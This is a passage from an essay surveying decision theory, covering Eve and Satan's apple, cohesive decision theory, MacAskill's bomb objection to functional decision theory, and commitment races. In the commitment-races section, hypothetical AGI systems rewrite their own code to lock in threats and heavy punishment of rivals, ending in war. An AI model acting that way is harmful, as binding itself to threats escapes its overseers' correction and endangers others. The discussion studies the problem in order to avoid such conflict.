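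A plan to take a million pieces and then stop doesn't help. When Satan offers the next piece, Eve can still accept it, and the argument for accepting is as good as it was before. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an Eve who can't influence her later choices is rationally required to get herself expelled. They try to make this easier to accept by replacing her with an infinite line of advisors in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. Advisor 37 can't affect what the others do and should therefore recommend taking piece 37. (If the advisors think alike, an evidential theorist could count one refusal as evidence of the rest. The three authors are causal theorists and reject this.)

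If Eve can bind herself at the start, she can commit to taking exactly a million pieces and get a result of almost 1. The commitment has to be extremely reliable, though. If for each later piece there were an independent one-in-ten-million chance that she would take it anyway, she would almost certainly take infinitely many.

A resolution can help to the extent that it binds later choices. In another of their examples, Fred must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins. If forming an intention at the start would make him more likely to keep saying "1", he is irrational not to form it. If it would have no effect, he has done nothing wrong by saying "0" for ever.

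Arntzenius and colleagues reject the objection that Eve's choices are irrational as a sequence, even if each is rational by itself. They argue that a norm for whole sequences couldn't motivate anybody, because people only face particular decisions at particular times. In their view, rational agents who can't bind themselves are exploited in some situations.

### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalizes this view into what he calls the Binding Principle, which holds that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. The three authors confirmed to him that this was their position. He rejects the principle by comparing it with another excuse that causal theorists have offered.

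In Gibbard and Harper's case of Death in Damascus, a man will spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death, who predicts very reliably, has already written down the city where he expects to find the man. If the man is inclined to go to Aleppo, he has reason to think Death will be there, so causal decision theory (CDT) favours Damascus. Once he is inclined to go to Damascus, CDT favours Aleppo for the same reason.

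In a version by Reed Richter, this instability harms the man. He starts halfway between the cities, thirsty and tired, an hour's walk from each. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside then. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there and turns back. If he follows CDT, he wanders for four hours and then hurries to whichever city is nearer.

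Some defenders of CDT point out that the instability tends to disappear if the man can perform a mixed act, which means letting a chance device choose for him. If he tosses a coin that Death can't predict, he has a 50% chance of survival. They might then say that bad results don't count against CDT if they arise only for agents who can't perform mixed acts.

Meacham replies that the man with the coin faces a different problem, so CDT's good advice to him doesn't excuse its bad advice to the man without a coin. Knowing everything would also be useful, but nobody thinks a decision theory may give terrible advice to people who don't. Likewise, he argues, if Eve would have been fine had she been able to bind herself, that only means she would have been fine in a different situation.

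He accepts a weaker principle, that a theory is not at fault for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding. This doesn't protect CDT, because a theory that tells Eve to do what she would have bound herself to do lets her stay in the Garden without binding. By CDT's own measure of expected value, Eve would do much better following a rule of taking the first 100 pieces than following CDT.

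This is a good argument against treating Eve's inability to bind herself as a complete excuse. As Meacham acknowledges, it doesn't show that CDT is false, because the rival theories may give worse advice in other cases. Philosophers often argue that preferences are irrational if they expose someone to a money pump, a series of attractive trades that leads to a sure loss. Eve is open to a money pump although her preferences have no obvious defect. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* concludes that if binding and similar remedies fail, money-pump arguments are invalid. That would protect CDT from this objection, but philosophers would lose a standard argument for consistent preferences.

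### Two formulas for commitments that nobody made

Meacham's alternative is cohesive decision theory. He gives two formulas for it, and the first is

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ).

CS is a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. A decision problem consists of the agent's credences, utilities and available acts at the time, so a strategy can assign different acts depending on what the agent has learned. Each wᵢ is a possible world, and Σᵢ sums the results over all of them. The agent's initial credence in wᵢ, supposing that it follows the strategy, is ic(wᵢ : CS), where the colon can be read evidentially or causally. Its initial utility for that world is iu(wᵢ). CoEU, or "cohesive expected utility", is the strategy's score, and the agent performs whatever act the highest-scoring strategy assigns to its present problem.

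The second formula is for an agent that judges by its present values and may not know what its initial credences were:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ).

Each icᵢ is one set of credences that the agent might have started with, and cr(icᵢ) is its present credence that it started with that set. The sum over j scores the strategy using one of these sets. In this sum, icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) is the initial credence in world wⱼ under the strategy, and u(wⱼ) is the agent's present utility for that world. The sum over i then averages the scores. How to define "initial credences" is a separate question about the choice of prior.

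The two formulas can give different results if the agent's values change. If an agent at first cares only about happiness and later cares only about money, the first formula requires it to keep promoting happiness, because its initial utilities still determine which strategy is best. It would collect money under the second formula. The first formula is therefore a much stronger commitment, since it ties an agent to its original values as well as its original probabilities.

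Both formulas allow Eve to stay in the Garden but don't require it. She has no best strategy, because taking one more piece is always better as long as she stops eventually. Meacham therefore lets an agent choose any strategy that comes close enough to the upper limit. If "close enough" means within a thousandth of 1, Eve may stop after 10 pieces or any larger finite number. But at the eleventh piece and every later one, some acceptable strategies have her stop and others have her continue. If she picks a new strategy each time, she could still take every piece. An imaginary commitment doesn't quite replace a real one here, because Eve could have made many good commitments and has to settle on one.

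A more basic objection is that Eve should act on her present credences. Meacham replies, as in the debate over priors, that defining reasonable action as maximising present expected utility already assumes the standard theory. This reply works against an objection that relies on that definition, but the objection can be made without it. An agent's present credences normally reflect everything its initial credences did, plus the evidence it has gained since. Cohesive decision theory uses that evidence to find the act that a strategy prescribes, but not to decide which strategy is best. The agent needs a reason to use its evidence in one step and not the other.

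Meacham supports the theory because it gives intuitively correct answers in cases like Eve's. But if intuitions about cases support the theory, they can count against it just as directly, and he admits that some do. The evidential version recommends taking only one box even when the million dollars and the extra thousand are both in plain view, and both versions give strange advice to people who expect to break their plans.

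### Predicting oneself or keeping to a plan

Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes there. Suppose an evening at home is worth 0 to her, an evening at the bar without drinking is worth 10, and an evening of drinking is worth −50. If she thinks she has an 80% chance of drinking, going to the bar is worth

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 50 = −38,

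and she should stay at home. This is sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts its later choices and does the best it can in light of them. Cohesive decision theory tells her to go, because the strategy of going and not drinking scores 10. The chance that she will fail to follow the strategy never enters the calculation.

A sophisticated chooser binds its later self when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, as the CDT agent does when it rewrites itself at 7 a.m. Otherwise, it accepts that its later self will do what looks best at the time. Because it never fixes a policy, it has no special difficulty with unforeseen situations and decides about them when they arise. But for the same reason, it gets no benefit from predictors who would have rewarded it for following a different policy.

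Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent carries out a plan because it adopted it, even if it would choose differently starting afresh. If a resolute Eve decided to stop after a million pieces, that decision gives her a reason to refuse the next one. Arntzenius and colleagues don't recognise this reason. The alcoholic can be resolute too, but going to the bar is worthwhile only if she is likely to keep her resolution. If she keeps it with probability r, going has an expected utility of 10r − 50(1 − r), which is positive when r is above 5/6. Meacham points out that cohesive decision theory doesn't need willpower, foresight or an earlier commitment, unlike McClennen's proposal and similar ones by Gauthier and the philosopher Michael Bratman.

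Gauthier evaluates the dispositions and plans that lead to acts. In *Morals by Agreement*, he holds that it can be rational to act on a disposition that was rational to have, even when another act would now lead to a better outcome. Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" also starts from dispositions to choose. Schwarz notes that cases like blackmail and the Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin motivate both theories, and that FDT closely resembles them. He also notes that the Yudkowsky and Soares draft he reviewed mentioned neither theory.

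The theories differ in when they fix a policy and how far it reaches:

| Theory | When it fixes the policy | In a situation nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated choice | Never | The agent decides afresh |
| Resolute choice | When the agent adopts a plan | The plan applies only if its terms are broad enough |
| Gauthier, Fisher | When the agent acquires a disposition | The disposition applies if it is general enough |
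| Cohesive decision theory | At no actual time, since the agent can work it out later from its initial credences | The strategy applies if the initial credences covered the situation |

The counterfactual mugging tests the last column, because Omega gives no notice. A resolute agent that never made a plan about such offers has nothing to keep to, so it may refuse to pay. An agent with a general disposition to honour bargains that would have been good to make in advance will pay, but someone who has merely learned to keep promises may not, since they promised Omega nothing. A cohesive agent pays if its initial credences gave heads a reasonable probability. (Possibilities that the agent had no concept of are a further problem, since no initial credence covers them.)

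Schwarz suggests that an agent's designer could get compliance more simply by changing what the agent wants. Donald, who faces blackmail over an indiscretion, would normally rather pay than expose the blackmailer and himself. If he is proud enough to prefer ruining them both, refusing is the best choice by his own standards, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone.

The same applies to twins under arrest. If both stay silent, they each serve one year, and if both confess, they each serve five. If only one confesses, that twin goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish twin does better by confessing, whatever the other does. A twin who cares equally about both sentences never does worse by staying silent, because silence makes the total 2 years instead of 10 if the other is silent, and the total is 10 either way if the other confesses.

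A designer can build in such values at creation, and the agent needs no external constraint or willpower because it is doing what it wants. But the method works only for problems where the designer has found suitable values. Schwarz says his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, though he thinks this hardly matters because such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours.

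### A bomb in plain view

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case in which an agent would die if it kept to a commitment it had never made. The agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb, and an agent that takes it will burn to death.

A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict which of two boxes it would take. She put a bomb in the left-hand box if she expected the agent to take the right-hand one, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take the left-hand one. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted the right-hand box, so she planted the bomb. The agent has a happy life. It is alone in the universe, so it has no reputation at stake and no future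 predictor will reward it.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the bomb. To see why, suppose that the simulated agent also saw a bomb, and that the agent values its life at $10 million. It can compare two policies for what to do if it sees a bomb, using the probabilities from before the prediction:

take the left-hand box: 10⁻²⁴ × $10,000,000 = an expected loss of $10⁻¹⁷

take the right-hand box: an expected loss of almost exactly $100.

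An agent whose policy is to take the left-hand box will find a bomb in it only if the predictor makes a mistake. Given these probabilities, that policy is better unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶. But the agent has now seen the bomb, so taking the left-hand box will cost it $10 million, and taking the other $100.

MacAskill says that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that is certain which situation it is in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. The principle is stated without expected utility, so MacAskill can use it without assuming the standard theory. Meacham had criticized the complaint about present credences for making that assumption. If nobody is ever entirely certain, MacAskill says, a similar principle would cover cases of near certainty.

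Demski replied in the comments that the case is a fair test only if we also count the agents who never see the bomb. Out of 10²⁴ agents whose policy is to take the left-hand box, about one burns to death, and the rest save $100 each. He compares the unlucky one to a gambler who accepts a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds in their favour, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. In game theory terms, UDT finds the best strategy for the whole game, even if that strategy isn't the best from every point onwards.

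The comparison with gambling explains why the policy was attractive, but a gambler who has lost usually has no choice left to make, while the agent can still save its life for $100. The agent is more like a gambler who has lost but could leave without paying, and having made a good bet doesn't by itself give that gambler a reason to pay. The question wouldn't arise if the agent had locked in its policy beforehand, but the dispute is about an agent that didn't.

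MacAskill also objects to judging choices by a prior at all. Suppose he expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. He thinks that judging by the prior would mean ordering avocado. Demski rightly answers that the best policy under the prior is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to like, just as the best policy for the urn was to use the information from the draws.

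### What the predictor simulated

One commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that the case against UDT depends on what the simulated agent saw. Suppose it saw an empty left-hand box. The best policy is then to take the left-hand box when it is empty and the right-hand box when the left one contains a bomb. The predictor sees the simulated agent take the empty box, so she leaves the real one empty unless she makes a mistake. If she makes a mistake, the agent pays $100 for the right-hand box and lives. The expected loss under the prior is $10⁻²², so UDT gives the same advice as MacAskill.

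The conflict remains if the simulated agent sees a bomb. An agent that cares only about itself might reason that if it is the simulation, it will soon cease to exist whatever it does, and if it is real, the left-hand box will kill it. It should therefore take the right-hand box. UDT can't reach this conclusion from selfish values because it assigns utilities to whole worlds, and these utilities don't identify any agent as "me".

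Another commenter objects that before opening its eyes, even this selfish agent would want to commit to taking the left-hand box. The reply is that it made no such commitment, so it can still choose to live. The first commenter sees no way to answer this without showing that such selfish values are mistaken. The second agrees that the agent would then be rational to pay the $100, and so accepts that an imaginary commitment doesn't bind a selfish agent that never made it.

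The case mentions a simulation because FDT's recommendation depends on how the predictor works. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), which defends FDT, relies on the assumption that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill points out that a predictor could make predictions without depending on that procedure. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. FDT would probably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. By the same reasoning, an FDT agent would pay the $100 if the predictor in the bomb case had based her prediction on the agent's nationality.

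MacAskill thinks there is no sharp line between a process that merely correlates with an agent's choice and one that predicts it, so a tiny change in how the predictor works could reverse FDT's advice. Demski replies that small changes can reverse the advice of any theory. For example, a CDT agent that is unsure what causes what will also change its choice when its credences cross some threshold. This answers the objection about sudden changes, but FDT still needs an account of when two processes depend on the same procedure. When there is a bomb in the box, whether the agent survives depends on that account.

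Schwarz makes a similar criticism using blackmail instead of a bomb. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying $1 once to a blackmailer who predicts responses very reliably but not infallibly, and they will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz calls it "insane" to refuse on the grounds that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, because this person is already being blackmailed. He admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their judgement from neutral premises.

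The two sides also measure success differently. Schwarz prefers to judge a theory by how well it does across many decision problems, however they came about, so an FDT agent's death counts in full. Demski weights each problem by how likely the agent is to end up in it, so the death gets a weight of one in a trillion trillion. Someone choosing a design before the prediction has good reason to use Demski's weights, but an agent that is looking at the bomb needs some further reason.

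### A theory of choice or a theory of commitment

MacAskill suggests that both sides may be right about different things. His "global" version of CDT evaluates acts, dispositions, rules and anything else by their effects. It can then be right to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma and also right to be someone who cooperates, for example because other people may be able to tell what sort of person one is and offer more chances to cooperate. Likewise, an agent that had not yet met the bomb's predictor could have reason to become disposed to take the left-hand box, even though taking it would be the wrong act.

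Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) makes a related proposal, in which decision theory covers which acts are rational and commitment theory covers when people should make their future selves act otherwise. Schmied asks readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to town only if he predicts that they will pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once there, he can't make them pay. Someone who has made the great commitment pays anyway, out of something like loyalty to their past self. In the bomb case, the same person takes the left-hand box and dies. Schmied's recommendations agree with FDT's, but they don't require anyone to call taking the left-hand box rational.

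This amounts to resolute choice with a single, very general plan, which fills the gap in McClennen's approach. The hitchhiker doesn't need to have thought about drivers in the desert, because the plan covers any commitment that would have been good. Schmied compares keeping the plan to telling oneself at night to get up early, and treats whether anyone could keep it when their life was at stake as an empirical question.

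Schmied considers it true by definition that making the great commitment is good. This is convincing for predictions made after the commitment, but a causal agent has no reason to extend the commitment to earlier predictions, as the example of Son-of-CDT illustrates. Schmied thinks this makes almost no difference to humans, since nobody has been predicting them closely enough to tell whether they would make the commitment. The argument is therefore weakest for a newly created program, whose code someone may have studied before it ran.

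One reader compares the proposal to the distinction in ethics between the best rule and the best act. The best rule to adopt can sometimes require an act that isn't the best one available, and a rational decision procedure can likewise sometimes produce irrational acts. Schmied replies that he ultimately disagrees. He believes the seemingly irrational act is correct, though he thinks defending this requires metaphysics. He separates choice from commitment to make FDT's advice easier to accept, but doesn't hold that view himself.

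In his reply to MacAskill, Demski argues against dividing the questions at all. He says the best decision procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should lead to the best acts. He counts it in FDT's favour that its procedures, policies and acts agree in this way, whereas CDT and EDT agents would often replace their own theories.

In his later work on what it means to put an agent into a decision problem, Demski compares agents to animals, whose parts work together. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water while its heart pumps blood. He thinks an agent's decisions should also share a purpose, so good advice about one decision shouldn't set it against the others. If one theory recommends building an agent that leaves the bomb's box empty, and another recommends that the agent act against its design, the two recommendations conflict. He suggests one possible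 test for such conflict, which is whether another way of deciding would be better when judged from some of the agent's decision points and worse from none.

Eve fails Demski's test. Her values never change and she learns nothing new during the offers, and at every piece she would rather follow a plan that stops somewhere than one that gets her expelled. An agent that sees the bomb, by contrast, has learned that keeping to its policy will kill it. Given what it now knows, taking the left-hand box would be far worse than paying $100 for the right-hand one, so paying passes Demski's test.

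The test would count against paying only if the agent still cared about the worlds in which the predictor was right, and Demski allows that it may not. He accepts that an agent can refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging if it wants good results only in the real world, whichever way the coin landed. Eve can see why she should keep to a plan without caring about other worlds, but an agent facing the bomb would have to give up its life for worlds it knows are not its own.

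## Early commitments against rivals, and possibilities not yet conceived

Unlike Newcomb's predictor, a rival has a stake in what the agent chooses, and may be deciding what to commit to at the same time. A new agent that knows almost nothing about its rivals can gain by settling its policy before it learns more, because the rivals may then have to adapt to that policy. But if the rivals reason the same way, they and the agent can all end up bound to conflicting policies.

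### Throwing out the steering wheel

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The illustrative payoffs below are the agent's, and the rival's mirror them.

| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3 | 1 |
| Agent goes straight | 4 | 0 |

Suppose that two drivers who haven't committed themselves will both swerve, so an uncommitted agent expects 3. The agent could instead throw out its steering wheel where its rival can see, which leaves it unable to swerve. If the rival yields with probability p, this commitment is worth

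4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p,

which is more than 3 only when p is above 0.75. An agent that puts p at 0.9 values the commitment at 3.6 and makes it.

A rival can exploit an agent that waits. Soto considers an agent that plans to wait and see what its rival does, and to be aggressive only if the rival isn't. A rival that knows about this plan will go straight, and the agent will swerve and get 1. An agent that expects some of its rivals to do this should value waiting at less than 3. If it values waiting at 2, committing has the higher expected value whenever p is above 0.5. An agent that fears others will commit early therefore has reason to commit at a lower p.

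If both drivers put p at 0.9, both throw out their wheels, and each gets 0. Thinking one step further doesn't help. If each concludes that the other is about to commit, both hold back, and then either could have gained by committing. The reasoning is stable only when each driver commits half the time. Committing is then worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, and waiting is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. The drivers crash in a quarter of their games and average 2 each, although they would each get 3 if neither committed.

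### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this pattern is general. He uses "consequentialists" to mean agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats, unless it is worried enough about its reputation. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control what the others do. Concern for reputation usually limits this, since handing over lunch money to a bully invites more bullying, but it may not be enough when the stakes are very high.

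Which agent commits "first" depends on the order in which each agent learns about the others, not on clock time. An agent gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. Suppose one agent starts running in March and another in June. If the March agent studies the June agent's design and works out what it will commit to before settling its own policy, the June agent has in effect committed first, although it doesn't exist yet. A new agent may therefore still be able to influence older ones, but it can lose its advantage by thinking about what they have committed to.

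Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so Kokotajlo expects consequentialists to want to do it as soon as possible. The pressure to do this early is greatest when others can follow an agent's reasoning and respond to it, because the agent can't bluff and the others may have already settled whatever it is still thinking about.

His example of a disaster involves two systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Each thinks briefly about game theory, then rewrites itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which is the product-of-gains rule that Geometric UDT borrows. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

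For example, suppose that A can gain up to 50 while B gains 100, and that each further unit for A reduces B's gain by two. Nash's solution gives A 50 and B 100. The most that either could get is 100, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them about 66.7 each. If A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, A asks for 66.7 and B asks for 100, and each sees the other as a bully. Although both committed to their rules only to protect themselves, those commitments lock them into a war when they meet years later.

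One objection is that no intelligent agent would make a commitment whose dangers are so obvious. Kokotajlo replies that agents are under pressure to commit before they are wise enough to see the dangers. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot. Both do better if they let the pot grow, but each gains by stopping just before the other would. Similarly, the agents would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

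People rarely carry out devastating threats, which might suggest that AGIs won't either. Kokotajlo answers that people are bad at binding themselves, while a program can change its code and may be able to prove to others that it has. An AGI may also be harder to retaliate against, and may not expect to meet other powerful agents who would take advantage of a reputation for weakness. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that the stakes are high enough to deserve much more thought, without claiming that races are the likely outcome.

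An agent could try to escape the pressure by refusing to model its rivals until it has chosen its own commitment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed this for artificial superintelligence (ASI), on the grounds that an agent can't give way to a commitment it hasn't thought about. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposal might keep a small overlap between two agents' demands from leading to disaster. In the game of Chicken, refusing to model the rival isn't enough, because two drivers who ignore each other can both decide to go straight.

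### Yudkowsky and Soto on what an agent should learn

Demski describes a UDT agent as one that tries to move first in every game, so that everyone else has to react to its rules. It also wants to know in detail how they will react. When two such agents meet, he writes, they race "to make the most uninformed decision".

Soto thinks this race is hard to avoid because an agent can learn about a rival without observing it. Even a rough guess at what the rival would do, or a moment's thought about its incentives, gives the agent some information about the rival's policy. The rival may be able to exploit an agent whose action depends on this information, but an agent whose action doesn't depend on it may crash into a rival it could have avoided. Soto's formal work on partly updateless agents describes this trade-off.

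He argues that no rule can settle the trade-off for every agent regardless of its beliefs. In the illustration above, an agent that expects rivals to yield with a probability of 0.9 commits to going straight whatever it learns. One that puts the probability at 0.6 values this commitment at only 2.4, so it stays flexible. Each is doing what its own prior recommends, and neither prior needs to be foolish. What happens when they meet depends on which priors they started with:

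| Who meets | What happens | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with p = 0.9 | They crash | 0 and 0 |
| One with p = 0.9 and one with p = 0.6 | The flexible one yields | 4 and 1 |
| Two agents with p = 0.6 | They both swerve | 3 and 3 |

The agents have to decide how far to let their actions depend on each other before they can find out which row they are in. Soto thinks a newly switched-on AGI that knows no more game theory than we do would be in our position. A few commitments would look clearly good and a few clearly bad, and it would have to judge the rest vaguely, without thinking too much.

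Yudkowsky objects to this picture of agents that are afraid to learn, arguing that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. He allows an exception for an agent that others punish for having learned something, though he thinks punishing it would also harm the punisher. In Chicken, seeing a rival throw out its steering wheel doesn't force an updateless agent to yield. The agent can still go straight if that is part of the policy that is best according to its prior.

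Soto agrees, and says that he called such agents "scared" only to make the idea easier for lay readers. But an agent still has to choose whether to go straight or swerve against a committed rival. Going straight leads to a crash if the rival can't swerve, and a policy of swerving gives rivals a reason to commit. An updateless agent uses its prior to choose, and another updateless agent with a different prior may choose a policy that clashes with it. So Yudkowsky is right that information itself doesn't harm the agent, but this doesn't help it choose well between the two policies.

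Several readers expected greater intelligence to solve the problem. Soto compares beating a human at Go, which gets easier as a player improves, with beating a copy of oneself, which doesn't, because the copy improves too. He thinks coordinating with other superintelligences may be more like playing the copy. Smarter agents can find better ways to reach agreement, but also better ways to trick each other into giving up a larger share. Anyone who expects the first ability to outpace the second needs a further argument.

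Competition might weed out the agents that commit most readily. Soto compares them to gamblers who maximise expected wealth and tend to go broke sooner than more cautious gamblers. If a crash is fatal and each rival yields with a probability of 0.9, a driver that always goes straight has about a 12% chance of surviving 20 games. He adds that flexible agents might lose most of what they have to the committed ones, so he doesn't predict which kind would last.

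### Refusing unfair demands at random

In a separate discussion, Yudkowsky argues that commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when someone else appears to be committed. In his example, he and another person are dividing $10. The other person demands $6 and threatens that both will otherwise get nothing. Yudkowsky thinks $5 each would be fair, so he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. However early the other person committed to the demand, they can then expect slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, and would have done at least as well by asking for $5.

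Under this policy, Yudkowsky gets an average of about $3.33, when he could have had $4 by giving in. He accepts the loss so that people who can foresee his response have no reason to make the demand. The policy also limits the losses from an honest disagreement. If both sides think they deserve $6 and one demands it, the other agrees with a probability just below 4/6, so they fail to reach a deal about a third of the time, which is much better than the war between Kokotajlo's two AGIs.

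But deterrence works only on those who respond to it. One critic of Yudkowsky's reply points out that a bully may have committed because, like its victim, it expected to lose bargaining power by compromising. If the bully set its demand when it expected most people to give in, and it refuses to reconsider, a random refusal costs both sides money and changes nothing. The critic concludes that a policy of resisting bullies is also a bet on what kinds of rivals exist.

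Kokotajlo agrees that fully rational agents would probably handle such cases well. But he worries that an early-stage AGI may have picked up CDT, EDT or ordinary game theory from its surroundings, and may act in a commitment race before it has learned anything better. Wei Dai is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and doesn't know how to turn what Yudkowsky would do in one game into a decision theory. Yudkowsky replied that he had only described properties a solution should have, and agreed that there is a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve.

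Kokotajlo suggests that an agent's first change to itself should be cautious. The agent would keep learning but put off thinking about what particular rivals might do until it had found a good way to bargain. Wyeth also wants agents to learn before they commit, but Kokotajlo singles out one subject to leave for later. His suggestion works only if the agent can recognise which thoughts are about rivals before it has them, and has enough time before it meets a rival.

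### Never having thought of something

An agent that commits early is likely to misjudge some probabilities, and it may also not have thought of some possibilities at all, which philosophers call unawareness. Unawareness differs from assigning a low probability. An agent that thinks there is a 1% chance that its rival never yields has included that case in its calculations and can raise the probability if it sees evidence, whereas an agent that has never thought of such a rival has no probability to update.

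The usual method of updating can't give a positive probability to a possibility the agent hadn't thought of. Suppose an agent is certain that either X or Y is true because it can't think of anything else. Conditioning on any evidence it receives will leave it certain that either X or Y is true. If it later thinks of a third possibility, Z, conditioning requires it to give Z a probability of zero, so it has to assign Z a probability in some other way.

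The agent could set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", which might make it more cautious about committing. But it would still need to know what to do once a particular possibility occurs to it, and whether its earlier policy should still bind it.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, take up this question for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. They worry that commitment races will push early AGIs into becoming updateless while they are still unaware of much that matters, such as the ideas of fairness that their rivals might hold. They distinguish two ways to be updateless:

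- **Closed-minded.** The agent ignores the new possibility and keeps following its current plan.
- **Open-minded.** The agent revises its prior to include the new possibility, then judges its plan again from the revised prior.

The revised prior is the one the agent now thinks it should have started with, had it been aware of everything it is aware of today. The agent then switches to the best policy under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions. In Meacham's terms, this is close to cohesive decision theory with an ur-prior that changes as the agent thinks of new possibilities.

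An open-minded agent is still updateless about observations. It pays Omega after seeing tails, because it had thought of tails from the start and merely observed how the coin landed. It would reconsider only if it thought of something new, such as a kind of Omega that punishes people who pay. Macé and colleagues object when an agent keeps a commitment it would never have made if it had thought of everything it now has in mind, but not when it keeps one that merely turned out badly.

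Being closed-minded doesn't always settle what an agent should do. Suppose an agent playing a board game discovers a rule that forbids its planned move. It can't follow its old policy, so it has to either find the closest legal substitute or revise the policy after all.

### Dropping a commitment in Chicken

The driver who expected rivals to yield with probability 0.9 committed to going straight, which it valued at 3.6. Suppose it only resolved to do this, and the steering wheel is still in the car. The driver then thinks of rivals it had never considered, who swerve for an uncommitted driver but never for a committed one, because they regard commitment as bullying.

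The driver decides that if it had thought of the new rivals at the start, it would have put the overall chance of a rival yielding at 0.5. Under this revised prior, the commitment is worth 4 × 0.5 = 2. Staying uncommitted is still worth 3, because the new rivals swerve for uncommitted drivers. An open-minded driver therefore drops its commitment, while a closed-minded one still values the commitment at 3.6 and goes straight.

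The driver has changed its mind only about what it should have believed before the game began, and has learned nothing about the rival in front of it. How much it changes its mind depends on how it sets the new prior, which *Open-minded updatelessness* leaves open. The driver could give every hypothesis about the rival equal probability. More realistically, it could consider what produces such rivals, for example whether evolution might have given some of them a preference for crashing.

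A third option, called reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses the same. The driver originally put the odds that its rival would yield at 9 to 1. If the driver gives the new kind of rival a probability w, the probability of yielding falls to 0.9 × (1 − w), which is 0.5 when w is 4/9. The driver drops the commitment whenever w is above 1/6, but reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine w. Some philosophers reject the rule because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. For example, a driver who realises that some rivals hate bullying might reasonably become less sure that the others are timid.

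### A predictor that dares

Macé and colleagues use a harder version of Chicken to compare several kinds of updateless agent. A perfect predictor works out Alice's policy, then chooses to swerve or dare (the paper's term for going straight). Alice sees the predictor's choice and makes her own. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after it dares, and −10 if they crash.

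If she would swerve after seeing the predictor dare, it dares and she gets −1. If she would dare regardless, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. The predictor moves first, but its move depends on her policy, so her best policy is to dare regardless.

Some predictors might be "crazy", which here means only that they dare whatever her policy is. They could have unusual preferences, or they might have made a commitment of their own. If Alice gives crazy predictors a probability c, her two policies are worth

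dare regardless: (1 − c) × 0 + c × (−10) = −10c

swerve if the predictor dares: −1.

She should be willing to swerve when c is above 1/10.

Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to dare regardless and is certain that the predictor will swerve, but it dares. She then realizes that some predictors might be crazy. If she is open-minded and thinks she should have given the two kinds equal probability, daring is worth −5 and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves.

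A normal predictor can foresee this, so it dares in order to make Alice think of crazy predictors and change her mind. She gets −1 from a predictor that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary can gain in this way by making it aware of something. They consider two versions of open-mindedness.

The *ex-ante optimal* version always follows the policy that is best according to the revised prior, even if this makes it exploitable. The *unexploitable* version does the same unless revising its policy would make it exploitable. In that case, it keeps to the policies it found acceptable before.

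| Version | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Ex-ante optimal, open-minded | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unexploitable, open-minded | 0 | −10 | −5 |

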